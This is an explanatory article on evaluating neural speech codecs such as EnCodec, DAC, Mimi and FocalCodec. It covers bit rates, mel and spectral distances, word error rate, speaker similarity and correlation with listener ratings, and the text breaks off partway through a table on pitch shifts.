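# How to evaluate reconstructed speech, and why comparing mel spectrograms misses speaker and word errors

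## What a speech codec reconstructs and what an evaluation must establish

A speech codec compresses recorded speech into a short code and turns that code back into sound. Phone networks, video calls and satellite links depend on codecs, because sending every sample of a recording takes far more capacity than is needed to convey the speech. In a conventional codec, engineers decide which parts of the signal to keep. A neural speech codec learns this from many hours of recordings. Its trained encoder and quantizer produce the code, and its trained decoder synthesises speech from it. Developers of language models also use neural codecs, because the code gives a model a sequence of discrete symbols to process, much as text does.

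A speech codec's decoder has no access to the original recording, so it reconstructs the speech from the code and from what it learned in training. The result can sound excellent and still contain a word the speaker didn't say, or a voice that is not quite the speaker's. An evaluation must check for each of these errors separately.

### One sentence through a codec

Suppose a woman takes two seconds to say "Leave the coat by the door", and the recording is passed through EnCodec, a codec from Meta AI. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) describes the codec's steps.

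The recording is a sequence of 48,000 numbers, called samples, with 24,000 for each second. The encoder, a stack of neural network layers, shortens this sequence by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8 in turn, so that every 320 samples (about 13 milliseconds) become one frame. A frame is a vector of 128 numbers describing the sound around that moment. The sentence becomes 150 frames, 75 for each second.

Sending those vectors would still take many bits. The quantizer therefore holds a codebook, a learned list of 1,024 standard vectors, and replaces each frame's vector with the index of the nearest entry. One codebook gives a crude approximation, so EnCodec takes the difference between the vector and the chosen entry, finds the nearest match for that difference in a second codebook, and can repeat the process with up to 32 codebooks. This method is called residual vector quantization. For example, using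 single numbers instead of vectors, if the value is 7.3 and the first codebook holds 0, 5 and 10, the nearest entry is 5, which leaves 2.3. If the second codebook holds −2, 0 and 2, the nearest entry is 2. The decoder adds 5 and 2 to get 7, which is off by 0.3.

With two codebooks, the code for the whole sentence is 300 entry numbers. The decoder looks them up in its own copy of the codebooks, adds the entries for each frame, and runs a mirror image of the encoder to produce 48,000 samples again. If the 300 numbers don't determine whether the woman said "coat" or "goat", the decoder still produces a sound at that point.

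Codec designs differ in almost every detail, but Pia (2026) describes the most common framework as an encoder, a quantizer and a decoder trained against an adversarial network (*Design Choices and Effective Evaluation of Modern Speech and Audio Codecs*, a talk from the research institute Fraunhofer IIS).

### Bit rate

Picking one entry out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, because 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024. In general an entry from a codebook of size K takes log₂K bits, and *QINCODEC* (2025) gives the usual formula for a codec with N codebooks and F frames a second:

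bit rate = N × log₂K × F

A codec that sends 50 codes a second from one codebook of 1,024 entries therefore runs at 1 × 10 × 50 = 500 bits per second (bps). EnCodec with two codebooks runs at 2 × 10 × 75 = 1,500 bps (1.5 kbps). At that rate, the two-second sentence takes 3,000 bits, compared with 768,000 uncompressed at 16 bits a sample, a 256-fold reduction. The formula gives the bitrate of the quantizer's output, which lossless compression can reduce further. EnCodec's optional small language model saves up to 40% this way.

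The words need very little of this bitrate. *Moshi* (2024), which describes a spoken-dialogue system, gives a rate of three to four text tokens (words or pieces of words) per second of English speech. Its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each takes about 15 bits, and the transcript needs about 45 to 60 bps. *From Hallucination to Articulation* (Yi and Kim, 2026) cites an estimate of about 100 bps as the minimum for speech communication. A 500 bps codec therefore has several times the bitrate the words need. But it also has to encode the voice, pitch and timing, and a sufficient bitrate doesn't ensure that it gives the words priority.

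### The codecs most often compared

- EnCodec runs at 1.5, 3, 6, 12 or 24 kbps on 24 kHz audio, depending on how many codebooks it uses.
- DAC is the Descript Audio Codec, which Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues (2023), in *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN*, built for 44.1 kHz sound of every kind, with 86 frames a second and nine 10-bit codebooks, or about 8 kbps.
- SNAC, by Siuzdak, Grötschla and Lanzendörfer (2024), in *SNAC*, runs its codebooks at different speeds: the speech version uses 12, 23 and 47 entries a second at 12 bits each, which adds up to 984 bps.
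- Mimi is the codec inside Moshi, with 12.5 frames a second and eight codebooks of 2,048 entries, or 1.1 kbps. Its designers trained the first codebook to carry linguistic content and left acoustic detail to the other seven, a division that *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (2026) found less clear-cut than they had described.
- SemantiCodec, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SemantiCodec*, has one codebook for content and one for acoustic detail, a decoder that builds sound by removing noise step by step, and rates from 0.31 to 1.40 kbps.
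- WavTokenizer, from *WavTokenizer* (2024), uses a single codebook and 40 or 75 entries a second. At 40 a second and 4,096 entries, that is 0.48 kbps.
- FocalCodec, by Della Libera, Paissan and colleagues (2025), in *FocalCodec*, also has a single codebook, of 8,192 entries, and runs at 0.65, 0.33 or 0.16 kbps. Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025), in *FocalCodec-Stream*, adapted it for live use with a delay of 80 milliseconds.
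- Opus is the conventional comparison, an internet standard that IETF's *RFC 6716* defines for rates from 6 kbps (speech) to 510 kbps (stereo music).

An evaluation should state a codec's bit rate as well as its name, because the same codec can run at several rates and sound very different at each. Mimi's designers describe it as running at 1.1 kbps, but Della Libera and colleagues tested it with five codebooks, at 0.69 kbps, and Lanzendörfer and Grötschla (2025), in *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs*, tested it at 4.4 kbps, which works out at 32 codebooks. For Opus, an evaluation should also state the version, because Opus is no longer purely conventional. Opus 1.6 has optional neural enhancement, and its developers report that it now beats EnCodec for quality at 9 kbps and above.

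### What a decoder does when the code holds too little

When a conventional codec has too few bits, listeners can hear that something is missing and ask the speaker to repeat it. At its lowest setting, Opus samples speech 8,000 times a second, which removes everything above 4 kHz and leaves the voice muffled. Yi and Kim note that older speech coders such as Codec 2 keep words intelligible below 1 kbps, but with lower sound quality.

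Neural codecs sound better than conventional ones at the same bitrate. In a test by Siuzdak and colleagues, audio experts rated speech from 0 to 100. At 6 kbps, they gave EnCodec, a neural codec, an average of 75.9 and Opus, a conventional one, 39.3. EnCodec scored about the same as Opus, 39.1, at only 1.5 kbps. But Yi and Kim describe a failure of neural codecs called phoneme hallucination, in which the decoder produces a clean speech sound that differs from the one spoken. They say this can happen when frames are too long to represent a single speech sound, or when codebooks have too few entries to keep similar sounds apart. In either case, "coat" and "goat" can end up with the same code.

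The training losses, the penalties that training reduces, explain why the decoder produces a clean consonant and not a smear. One is the mel distance, the average absolute difference between the log mel spectrograms of the original and the reconstruction. A mel spectrogram is a table of sound energy over time, in frequency bands that get wider at higher frequencies, roughly as in human hearing. Another loss is the adversarial loss, which uses discriminators, networks trained alongside the codec to score how much a clip resembles a real recording. This loss penalises the decoder when its output scores low. In EnCodec, the penalty from each discriminator D is max(0, 1 − D(x̂)), where x̂ is the reconstruction.

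Suppose a code fits two words equally well, and in some band of the spectrogram one word has energy 0 and the other has energy 10. An output of 5 is wrong by 5 whichever word was spoken. An output of 10 is wrong by 0 half the time and by 10 the other half, so it is also wrong by 5 on average. The mel distance therefore favours neither output, but the adversarial loss penalizes the 5, because neither word has that energy and a discriminator can learn to detect this. Training therefore pushes the decoder towards one clear word, even if it is the wrong one. The adversarial loss doesn't compare the output with the original recording, so it is no higher for a well-pronounced "goat" than for a well-pronounced "coat".

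Other losses, such as the mel distance and feature matching, compare the reconstruction with the original. Feature matching compares the discriminators' internal responses to the two clips. Kumar and colleagues weight the mel loss at 15, feature matching at 2 and the adversarial loss at 1, but the raw losses differ in scale, so the weights do not show how much each contributes. All of these losses compare sound, without a term for which word was said.

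*Moshi* reports an experiment in which the Mimi codec was trained without the mel loss, using only the adversarial and feature-matching terms. Computed quality metrics got much worse, but listeners rated the audio much higher. A codec's output can evidently match the original's spectrogram less closely and sound better as a result.

### Four questions

Pia finds no widely adopted method for evaluating codecs. Evaluation is difficult partly because "is this a good reconstruction?" combines four questions: whether it sounds good, whether the words are the same, whether the speaker is the same, and whether people or software can tell it from a recording. A reconstruction can easily do well on some of these and badly on others, as some invented reconstructions of the woman's sentence show.

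| Reconstruction | Sounds good | Same words | Same speaker | Passes for a recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, in her voice, but with "goat" for "coat" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Clean, every word right, in a younger woman's voice | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Buzzing, every word clear, recognisably her | no | yes | yes | no |
| Clean, every word right, in her voice, with a faint regular pattern | yes | yes | yes | to people, but not to software |

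The "goat" case is hard to catch in practice, because a listener who never heard the original has no reason to suspect an error. The last column is easy to confuse with the first, but they differ because a real call from a noisy station sounds bad and is still a recording. Conversely, Lanzendörfer and Grötschla found that experienced listeners sometimes could not tell DAC's speech from the original, though this doesn't show what software would detect. Whether codec output can be detected also matters for speech generators, because some use codec decoders to produce their sound.

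What an evaluation can establish depends partly on which recordings it uses. A reference-based, or intrusive, metric compares the reconstruction with the original. PESQ, a long-established quality score for telephone speech, works this way. A reference-free, or non-intrusive, metric uses only the reconstruction. A common example is UTMOS, a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings. *Assessing Speech Quality Metrics for Evaluation of Neural Audio Codecs* (Mack, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2025) explains that interest in reference-free metrics has been growing and that they are useful when no original is available. But without the original, they cannot establish that the woman said "coat". A reference-based metric does use the original, although most such metrics compare sounds and not words.

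### Error rates and correlation

Word error rate (WER) is the standard measure for the second question. A transcriber, usually a speech recogniser, transcribes the reconstruction, and WER is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If the transcript of "Leave the coat by the door" is "Leave the goat by door", one word is wrong and one is missing out of six, so the WER is 2/6, or 33%. Added words can push it above 100%. The recogniser also makes mistakes of its own. On recordings that had not been through a codec, Yi and Kim got 0.95% from one recogniser and 1.74% from another.

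Della Libera and colleagues report a differential WER, which measures errors relative to the original recording, so the original scores zero. They measure speaker similarity by comparing speaker embeddings, which are vectors computed from speech so that recordings of the same person lie close together. Their results for the three versions of FocalCodec on read English speech show that the questions can have different answers.

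| Version | UTMOS (predicted rating, 1 to 5) | Differential WER | Speaker similarity (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 4.09 | 0% | 100 |
| 0.65 kbps | 4.05 | 2.18% | 97.4 |
| 0.33 kbps | 4.14 | 3.30% | 96.3 |
| 0.16 kbps | 4.22 | 7.94% | 93.9 |

As the bitrate falls, predicted quality rises above that of the original speech, while the words and the voice are reproduced less accurately. UTMOS only predicts listeners' ratings, so it may overrate speech at the lowest bitrate. The same study reports a more extreme result for another codec, Stable Codec, which was trained only on English. On speech in seven other languages, it scored 3.47 for quality, against 2.84 for the originals, but had a differential WER of 57%.

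Equal error rate (EER) applies to yes-or-no decisions made from a score. A speaker verification system, for example, compares the embeddings of two recordings and accepts them as the same person if their similarity is above a threshold. Suppose it is tested on ten pairs from the same person and ten from different people. At a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly rejects one same-person pair and wrongly accepts three different-person pairs. At 0.7, it rejects four and accepts one. At 0.6, it wrongly rejects two and wrongly accepts two, so both error rates are 20%, and that shared rate is the EER. Random guessing gives 50%. EER is also used to evaluate software that distinguishes synthetic speech from recordings, where a low EER means the software catches most of the synthetic clips.

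Correlation measures how closely a computed metric follows listeners' ratings. Pearson correlation measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks. Kendall correlation is the number of item pairs that the two scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

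Imagine four codecs that listeners rate 20, 40, 80 and 85 out of 100, and a metric that gives them 1.5, 2.5, 4.3 and 4.2. The Pearson correlation is 0.99, but the metric ranks the best two codecs in the wrong order, so anyone using it to choose the best codec would choose the wrong one. Spearman's correlation is 0.8, and Kendall's is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Two sets of scores can correlate highly and still disagree. A metric that always came out one point too low would still correlate perfectly. Pia reports that when listeners in a laboratory and a crowd of online listeners rated the same set of codecs, their ratings correlated at 0.929 by both Pearson and Spearman but differed by an average of 0.57 points on a five-point scale.

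## Preparing the recordings and comparing their mel spectrograms

Comparing two audio files measures every difference between them, including those unrelated to the codec's accuracy. A small change in volume, or a delay too short to notice, can add more to a mel distance than all of the codec's real errors, so the files need preparing before they are compared.

### Preparing the files

The clips should come from speakers who are not in the codec's training data. A codec may reproduce voices it was trained on better than new ones, so testing it on its training speakers can make it look more accurate than it will be in use. If only one of two codecs was trained on the test speakers, the comparison may favor that codec. Kumar and colleagues kept two speakers out of DAC's training data for this reason.

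Every codec also needs to be tested on the same clips, because mel distance can vary with the recordings. In *Low Bitrate High-Quality RVQGAN-based Discrete Speech Tokenizer*, Shechtman and Dekel (2024) ran the 24 kHz version of DAC with 32 codebooks on several test sets. Its mel distance was 0.22 on one set of studio recordings and 0.56 on another high-quality set, although PESQ, the telephone quality score, was 4.5 on both.

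The next step is to convert the recordings to a common sampling rate. A file can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so a 24 kHz file stops at 12 kHz and a 44.1 kHz file at 22.05 kHz. If the original is at 44.1 kHz and the codec works at 24 kHz, everything in the original above 12 kHz counts as an error. Kumar and colleagues measured EnCodec at 24 kbps in comparisons at both sampling rates. In the 44.1 kHz comparison, its mel distance was 1.61, worse than the 1.39 of DAC at 1.78 kbps. In the 24 kHz comparison, it was 1.05, better than the 1.48 of a 24 kHz DAC at 1.5 kbps.

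There are two reasonable ways to match the sample rates of the original and the reconstruction. Mack and colleagues converted the original to each codec's own rate, which tests a codec only on the frequencies it was built to carry. Lanzendörfer and Grötschla converted everything to 48 kHz, which treats missing high frequencies as a loss. Mixing the two methods in one table causes problems. *MelTok* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a full-band mel distance of 0.44 for its own codec and 0.38 for a rival, UniCodec, which was compared with originals reduced to 24 kHz. The paper labels the difference, but a reader who misses the label will rank the codecs on distances that aren't comparable.

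A file's stated sample rate can also be misleading. Li and colleagues warn that collections of 44 and 48 kHz audio often include upsampled 16 kHz recordings. These files have no content above 8 kHz, so if a codec adds a faint hiss there, the logarithm in the mel spectrogram turns it into a large distance.

A difference in loudness alone can increase the mel distance. Suppose a reconstruction is perfect except that its amplitude is half the original's, a drop of 6 decibels (dB). The base-10 logarithm of every magnitude falls by 0.30, so the mel distance is 0.30. Multiplying the whole reconstruction by one number, chosen so that both files have the same overall loudness, removes this error. Lanzendörfer and Grötschla set their listening-test clips to −28 dB, but for a distance the exact target matters less than using the same one for both files. Adjusting the volume separately in each frame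 would hide real errors, such as a word that fades out too early.

The last step is to remove the codec's delay. With the 80-millisecond delay of FocalCodec's live version and a spectrogram frame every 10 milliseconds, each frame of the original is compared with one from eight frames earlier in the speech, and the vowel of "coat" may be set against its "c". To find the delay, the evaluator slides one file along the other and computes the cross-correlation at each shift d:

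R(d) = Σₙ x(n) · x̂(n + d)

Here x is the original and x̂ is the reconstruction. The shift with the highest R is the delay, and the evaluator trims that many samples from the start of the reconstruction. Neural codecs don't preserve the waveform exactly, so the peak in R may be clearer if x and x̂ are the two files' loudness curves instead of their raw samples.

*From Spikes to Speech* (2025) resynthesises speech from simulated activity in the auditory nerve. It removes a slight delay with dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes one recording to fit the other. If the delay is constant, shifting one recording by a fixed amount is safer, because warping can also remove the codec's own timing errors from the comparison.

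A simple check is to put a copy of the original through the same preparation but not through the codec. Any distance between the copy and the original then comes from the preparation.

### Computing a mel spectrogram

*Ultra-Low-Bitrate Mel-Spectrogram-based Neural Speech Coding* (Du, Ai and colleagues, 2026) presents FMelCodec, a codec that compresses the mel spectrogram itself to 250 bps. The steps below use the paper's settings for 16 kHz speech, which are typical.

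The computation first cuts the recording into overlapping frames of 640 samples (40 milliseconds), with a new frame every 160 samples (10 milliseconds). The two-second sentence "Leave the coat by the door" gives about 200 frames. The computation then multiplies each frame by a window, a curve that fades the frame's edges towards zero. Cheuk, Anderson and colleagues (2019) explain in *nnAudio* that an abrupt cut would create high frequencies that aren't in the recording.

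The Fourier transform then measures how much of each frequency a frame contains:

X(t, k) = Σₙ w(n) · x(t, n) · e^(−2πikn/N)

Here x(t, n) is sample n of frame t, w is the window and N is the length of the transform. The magnitude of X(t, k) is the strength of the frequency k × (sampling rate)/N in frame t. Padding each frame with zeros to reach N = 1,024 gives 513 values per frame, at frequencies from 0 to 8,000 Hz. The full table of X(t, k) is called the short-time Fourier transform (STFT).

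A longer window separates closer frequencies but locates sounds less precisely in time. The smallest frequency difference a window can resolve, in hertz, is roughly 1 divided by its length in seconds. A 40-millisecond window can separate frequencies 25 Hz apart. A 5-millisecond window can separate only those at least 200 Hz apart, but it can place a click to within 5 milliseconds.

Next, the 513 values are grouped into 80 bands, spaced evenly on the mel scale. This scale is an attempt to make equal steps sound like equal steps in pitch. A common formula is

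m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

where f is the frequency in hertz. It puts 1,000 Hz at 1,000 mels, 4,000 Hz at 2,146 and 8,000 Hz at 2,840. As a result, 28 of the 80 bands have their centres below 1,000 Hz and only 19 have them between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz.

Each band is a triangular filter whose weight rises from 0 at the centre of the band below to a peak at its own centre, then falls to 0 at the centre of the band above. Cheuk and colleagues give an example with four bands between 0 and 500 Hz. The lowest band covers 0 to 168 Hz and the next covers 80 to 267 Hz, so a tone at 150 Hz contributes to both. Tones at 400 and 450 Hz both fall in the top band alone, so the mel spectrogram does not separate them.

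The last step is the logarithm. Li and colleagues write the whole result as

S(t, m) = log Σₖ H(m, k) · |X(t, k)|²

where H(m, k) is the weight of frequency k in band m. Without the logarithm, loud vowels would swamp quiet consonants. Since the logarithm of zero is undefined, software replaces very small values with a fixed minimum, called a floor, or adds a small constant to every value.

### Why distances with different settings don't compare

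*Spectrogram Patch Codec* (Chary and Arjona Ramirez, 2025) describes another codec that compresses mel spectrograms. Its settings are close to FMelCodec's, but others vary widely.

| Source | Sampling rate | Window | Step | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 16 kHz | 40 ms | 10 ms | 80 |
| Chary and Arjona Ramirez | 16 kHz | 32 ms | 8 ms | 80 |
| Li and colleagues | 44.1 kHz | 23 ms | 6 ms | 96 |
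| Cheuk and colleagues (software defaults) | 22.05 kHz | 93 ms | 23 ms | 128 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 44.1 kHz | seven, from 0.7 to 46 ms | a quarter of the window | 5 to 320 |

Even the mel formula varies, which changes where the band edges fall. The default in librosa, a widely used audio library, is linear up to 1,000 Hz and logarithmic above it.

The choice of logarithm has an especially large effect. For the reconstruction at half amplitude, with no other error, the distance depends on how the spectrogram was computed:

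| Values in the spectrogram | Mel distance |
|---|---|
| Base-10 logarithm of magnitude | 0.30 |
| Base-10 logarithm of power (magnitude squared) | 0.60 |
| Natural logarithm of magnitude | 0.69 |
| Natural logarithm of power | 1.39 |

Scaling and the handling of small values also affect the distance, and are easy to overlook. *MetaPerch* (2026), a study of animal sounds, multiplies its log values by 0.1, which makes every distance ten times smaller. It also uses a floor of 0.00001, while *I'm Sorry for Your Loss* (2020), a study that found spectral distances measure pitch differences poorly, adds 0.0001 before taking the logarithm. The floor or added constant determines how much faint noise in a silence counts. A mel distance is therefore meaningful only when compared with others that the same code computed on the same clips.

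### Reading the picture

A spectrogram usually shows time from left to right and frequency from bottom to top, with brighter colours for more energy. The original and the reconstruction need the same axes and colour scale, because otherwise differences in plotting can look like differences in the audio.

The vowel in "leave" appears as a stack of thin horizontal lines. These are the pitch harmonics, which lie at multiples of the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. If the woman's pitch is 200 Hz, they lie at 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on, and they rise and fall with her pitch. With 80 mel bands, they are distinct near the bottom and merge higher up, where the bands are wider. The broader bright regions across them are formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that distinguish one vowel from another. The "ee" of "leave" has one formant near the bottom and the next above 2,000 Hz, while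 the "oa" of "coat" has two close together in the lower part of the picture.

Consonants look different. The "c" of "coat" appears as a dark gap during the short silence when the tongue blocks the air, then as a narrow vertical stripe when the air bursts out. Fricatives such as "s", which are made by forcing air through a narrow opening, appear as a speckled patch without lines, mostly in the upper part of the picture.

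Codec damage changes these patterns in recognisable ways:

- Lost high frequencies leave a sharp horizontal edge with nothing above it.
- A click is a thin vertical line through most of the picture, at a moment where no consonant has a burst.
- Smearing thickens the harmonics and spreads the bursts sideways, and it turns the speckle of an "s" into an even haze. Li and colleagues say that over-smoothed spectrograms lead to muffled, unnatural speech.
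- Noise fills in the dark gaps before consonants.
- Broken or wandering harmonics mean that the codec has lost track of the pitch.

Du and colleagues show spectrograms of one test sentence as natural speech and as decoded by FMelCodec and its competitors. As a useful control, they also show the sentence after it has passed only through HiFi-GAN, the network that turns FMelCodec's spectrograms into sound. Any damage in that picture comes from HiFi-GAN, not from the compression. They report that FMelCodec kept the harmonics and pitch steadier than the others did, that DAC's pitch tracks were disrupted at 250 bps, and that SemantiCodec's harmonics were weak between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. Readers can check these observations against the spectrograms, but a single sentence could suit one codec unusually well.

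Chary and Arjona Ramirez reduce that risk by printing the spectrograms of several randomly chosen originals, each beside that of its reconstruction. They note that the formants are in place and that fine harmonic detail at high frequencies is slightly smoothed. They also take the close match as a sign that the speech is intelligible, which is harder to justify. Their codec scored 0.844 at 7.5 kbps on STOI, a computed estimate of intelligibility with a maximum of 1, while EnCodec scored 0.921 at 6 kbps.

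Looking at the spectrograms can also reveal damage that barely affects the computed distances. While developing DAC, Kumar and colleagues tried a discriminator that works on separate frequency bands. It hardly changed the spectral distances, but the spectrograms showed less aliasing (false high-frequency energy created by the decoder's upsampling layers), and they kept the discriminator.

### The formulas

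For log mel spectrograms S (the original) and Ŝ (the reconstruction), each with T frames and M bands, the formula for the mel distance is:

mel distance = (1/TM) · Σₜ Σₘ |S(t, m) − Ŝ(t, m)|

A single window length favours either fine timing or fine pitch, so many codec developers compute the distance at several lengths and add the results. Giniès, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic-Percussive Disentangled Neural Audio Codec for Bandwidth Extension*, write this multi-resolution mel distance as

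Σᵢ ‖log₁₀ Melᵢ(x) − log₁₀ Melᵢ(x̂)‖₁

where Melᵢ is the mel spectrogram at setting i, and the double bars with a small 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. Like Kumar and colleagues, they use windows of 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 samples, with 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 bands. The number of bands has to shrink with the window. A 32-sample window yields only 17 frequencies, and Kumar and colleagues found that EnCodec's fixed 64 bands leave holes in the spectrogram at short windows. Taken literally, the formula gives a sum that grows with the length of the clip, so an evaluation should say whether it uses sums or averages.

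The STFT distance leaves out the mel filters and compares the K frequencies directly:

STFT distance = (1/TK) · Σₜ Σₖ |log|X(t, k)| − log|X̂(t, k)||

The STFT distance is also often summed over several window lengths. Kumar and colleagues use windows of 2,048 and 512 samples, and they note that this distance reflects high-frequency errors better than the mel distance does. For a 44.1 kHz recording, frequencies above 12 kHz make up 46% of the STFT's range but only about 17% of the mel scale.

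Log-spectral distance (LSD) also compares the STFTs, but it squares the differences within each frame, which gives large errors more weight. *CFMDCTCodec* (2026) is a recent codec paper that reports it. The usual formula is

LSD = (1/T) · Σₜ √[(1/K) · Σₖ (log₁₀|X(t, k)|² − log₁₀|X̂(t, k)|²)²]

Mel-cepstral distortion (MCD) compares the broad shape of the spectrum. A cosine transform turns each frame's log mel values into coefficients c(t, 0), c(t, 1), c(t, 2) and so on. Number 0 is the frame's overall level, low numbers describe broad features such as formants, and high numbers describe fine detail. In the form that *ConvS2S-VC* (2018) uses for each frame, the distortion in decibels is

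MCD(t) = (10/ln 10) · √[2 · Σ (c(t, d) − ĉ(t, d))²]

The sum leaves out the level coefficient, so a uniform change of volume has no effect. The MCD of a clip is usually the average over its frames.

Papers use versions of this formula that differ too much for their published values to be compared. *Effective Use of Variational Embedding Capacity in Expressive End-to-End Speech Synthesis* (2019) computes the distance over 13 coefficients without the factors of 10/ln 10 and √2, so its values are about six times smaller. *EEG-to-Voice Decoding of Spoken and Imagined speech Using Non-Invasive EEG* (2025) uses 24 coefficients, removes silent frames and averages the squared differences before taking the root.

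Du and colleagues report an MCD of 4.66 dB for the DAC codec retrained to run at 250 bps. Listeners rated its speech only 2.37 out of 5 for naturalness. Chary and Arjona Ramirez report an MCD of 19.89 for DAC at 8 kbps. If both papers calculated MCD the same way, DAC would be about four times less accurate at 32 times the bit rate, so the calculations must differ.

All of these formulas assume that frame 50 of one file corresponds to frame 50 of the other. This normally holds for a codec once the evaluator has removed the delay, but it fails for systems that change the timing of speech, such as text-to-speech. *Fast DCTTS* (2021) points out that a direct comparison works badly when the output skips or repeats a sound. Dynamic time warping solves this by finding the cheapest way to match the frames in order. If d(i, j) is the distance between frame i of the original and frame j of the reconstruction,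 the lowest total cost of reaching that pair is

C(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)]

Each step of the warping repeats a frame of the reconstruction, repeats a frame of the original, or moves forward in both. Suppose the original's frames are 0, 5, 9 and the reconstruction's are 0, 0, 5, 9. Comparing the first three frames directly gives differences of 0, 5 and 4. Warping matches the original's 0 to both zeros, so the total difference is 0. That total doesn't reflect that the first sound lasts twice as long in the reconstruction, so *Fast DCTTS* adds penalties for repeating and skipping.

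### A worked example

This example uses two frames with three bands each (low, middle and high), where each value is the base-10 logarithm of the band's energy. The first frame is a vowel, with most of its energy in the low band, and the second is an "s", with most of its energy in the high band. Reconstruction A has lost energy in the high band, and reconstruction B is 5 dB too quiet throughout.

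| | Vowel frame | "s" frame |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Reconstruction A | 3, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Reconstruction B | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 |

For A, the absolute differences are 0, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 2. Their sum is 3, and dividing by the six cells gives a mel distance of 0.5. For B, all six differences are 0.5, so the mel distance is also 0.5.

The other formulas give A and B different scores. If the three bands stand in for the STFT's frequencies, A's log-spectral distance is √(1/3) = 0.58 in the vowel frame and √(4/3) = 1.15 in the "s" frame, an average of 0.87. B's is 0.5. A's MCD, computed from a cosine transform of the three bands, is 4.7 dB in the vowel frame and 9.4 dB in the "s" frame, an average of 7.1 dB. B's is 0 dB, because only its level has changed.

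| | Mel distance | Log-spectral distance | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (weak high band) | 0.50 | 0.87 | 7.1 dB |
| B (too quiet) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 dB |

Matching the loudness first would have removed B's error from all three columns.

### What these comparisons do well

Spectral distances are quick to compute, need no listeners, and reliably reveal gross failures. In the 44.1 kHz comparison by Kumar and colleagues, Opus at 8 kbps kept nothing above 4 kHz and had a mel distance of 3.60. At 14 kbps it kept frequencies up to 16 kHz, and the distance fell to 1.23.

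Mel distances are also good for tracking one codec through training or across settings, since the clips and the code stay the same. If the distance keeps falling on the training clips but starts to rise on held-out speakers, the codec is fitting its training data too closely. Shechtman and Dekel found that DAC's mel distance on their studio recordings fell steadily from 0.69 with one codebook to 0.22 with 32. Retraining DAC on speech alone lowered the 32-codebook distance to 0.15, but the original model's output was already almost indistinguishable from the recordings, so retraining made no significant difference to listeners. Shechtman and Dekel conclude that such metrics can show trends but don't reliably predict audible distortion.

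That is a reason to be cautious about small gains. *LLM-Codec* (Chung, Chen and Lee, 2026) highlights a mel distance for speech 5.0% lower than that of the original codec. This reduction shows that the changes to training didn't make the spectrogram match worse, but it can't show whether anyone would hear an improvement.

Before averaging, the differences |S(t, m) − Ŝ(t, m)| show where in time and frequency an error lies. In the worked example, averaging over time gives 0, 0 and 1.5 for A's three bands, so all of A's error is in the high band. For B, it gives 0.5 in every band. Averaging over the bands instead gives a curve over time, and an evaluator can listen to the moments where it peaks.

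The frequencies where an error occurs can also reveal its cause. When Kumar and colleagues trained DAC without controlling the mix of recordings, its output stopped at about 18 kHz. Most of their training data had been through MPEG audio compression, which cuts off at roughly that frequency. They then included recordings known to contain the full frequency range in every training batch, and DAC reproduced the missing frequencies.

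## Why a close mel spectrogram can hide a different word or speaker

A reconstruction can turn "coat" into "goat" and still have a mel spectrogram that looks right. Most of the evidence about words and voices remains in the spectrogram, but a comparison can miss it because averaging dilutes a short error and people are poor at reading speech from a picture. In that case, a better way to compare the spectrograms is enough. A different representation of the sound is needed only if computing the spectrogram removed the evidence.

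### What a mel spectrogram leaves out

The Fourier transform gives each frequency in a frame a magnitude and a phase, which is the frequency's position in its cycle. A mel spectrogram keeps only the magnitudes. For example, multiplying every sample of a recording by −1 turns its peaks into troughs but doesn't change the mel spectrogram, and listeners hear no difference.

A decoder that works from a mel spectrogram therefore has to generate the phase itself. *Spectral Codecs* (Langman, Jukić and colleagues, 2024) compares codecs that compress the waveform with codecs that compress an 80-band mel spectrogram, all at 6.9 kbps. It tests each kind with residual vector quantization (RVQ) and with finite scalar quantization (FSQ), which rounds each number to one of a few fixed levels. It also tests HiFi-GAN on unquantized mel spectrograms. SI-SDR, measured in decibels, compares two waveforms sample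 by sample, and higher values mean a closer match.

| What the system received | Mel distance | SI-SDR | Listeners' average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | – | – | 3.96 |
| Waveform, RVQ | 0.115 | 7.9 dB | 3.75 |
| Waveform, FSQ | 0.114 | 7.8 dB | 3.89 |
| Mel spectrogram, RVQ | 0.102 | −23.6 dB | 3.89 |
| Mel spectrogram, FSQ | 0.109 | −22.9 dB | 3.80 |
| Mel spectrogram, uncompressed | 0.071 | −23.1 dB | 3.71 |

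At −23 dB, the mismatched part of the waveform has about 200 times the energy of the matching part. The mel-based systems did very badly by that measure, yet listeners rated them about as highly as the waveform codecs. A decoder can evidently generate phase that differs from the original without making the speech sound much worse.

The mel bands also blur fine differences in frequency. Eighty triangular bands need 82 edge points, so they divide the range from 0 to 2,840 mels (8,000 Hz) into 81 steps of about 35 mels. In hertz, the spacing of the bands near a frequency f is

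spacing ≈ 0.031 × (700 + f)

which gives about 25 Hz near 100 Hz and 115 Hz near 3,000 Hz.

Suppose a codec raises the woman's 200 Hz pitch by 5%, slightly less than the step between adjacent piano keys, and her formants by 3%, as if her throat and mouth were a little shorter.

| Feature | Shift | Band spacing there | Shift in bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch, 200 Hz | 10 Hz | 28 Hz | 0.4 |
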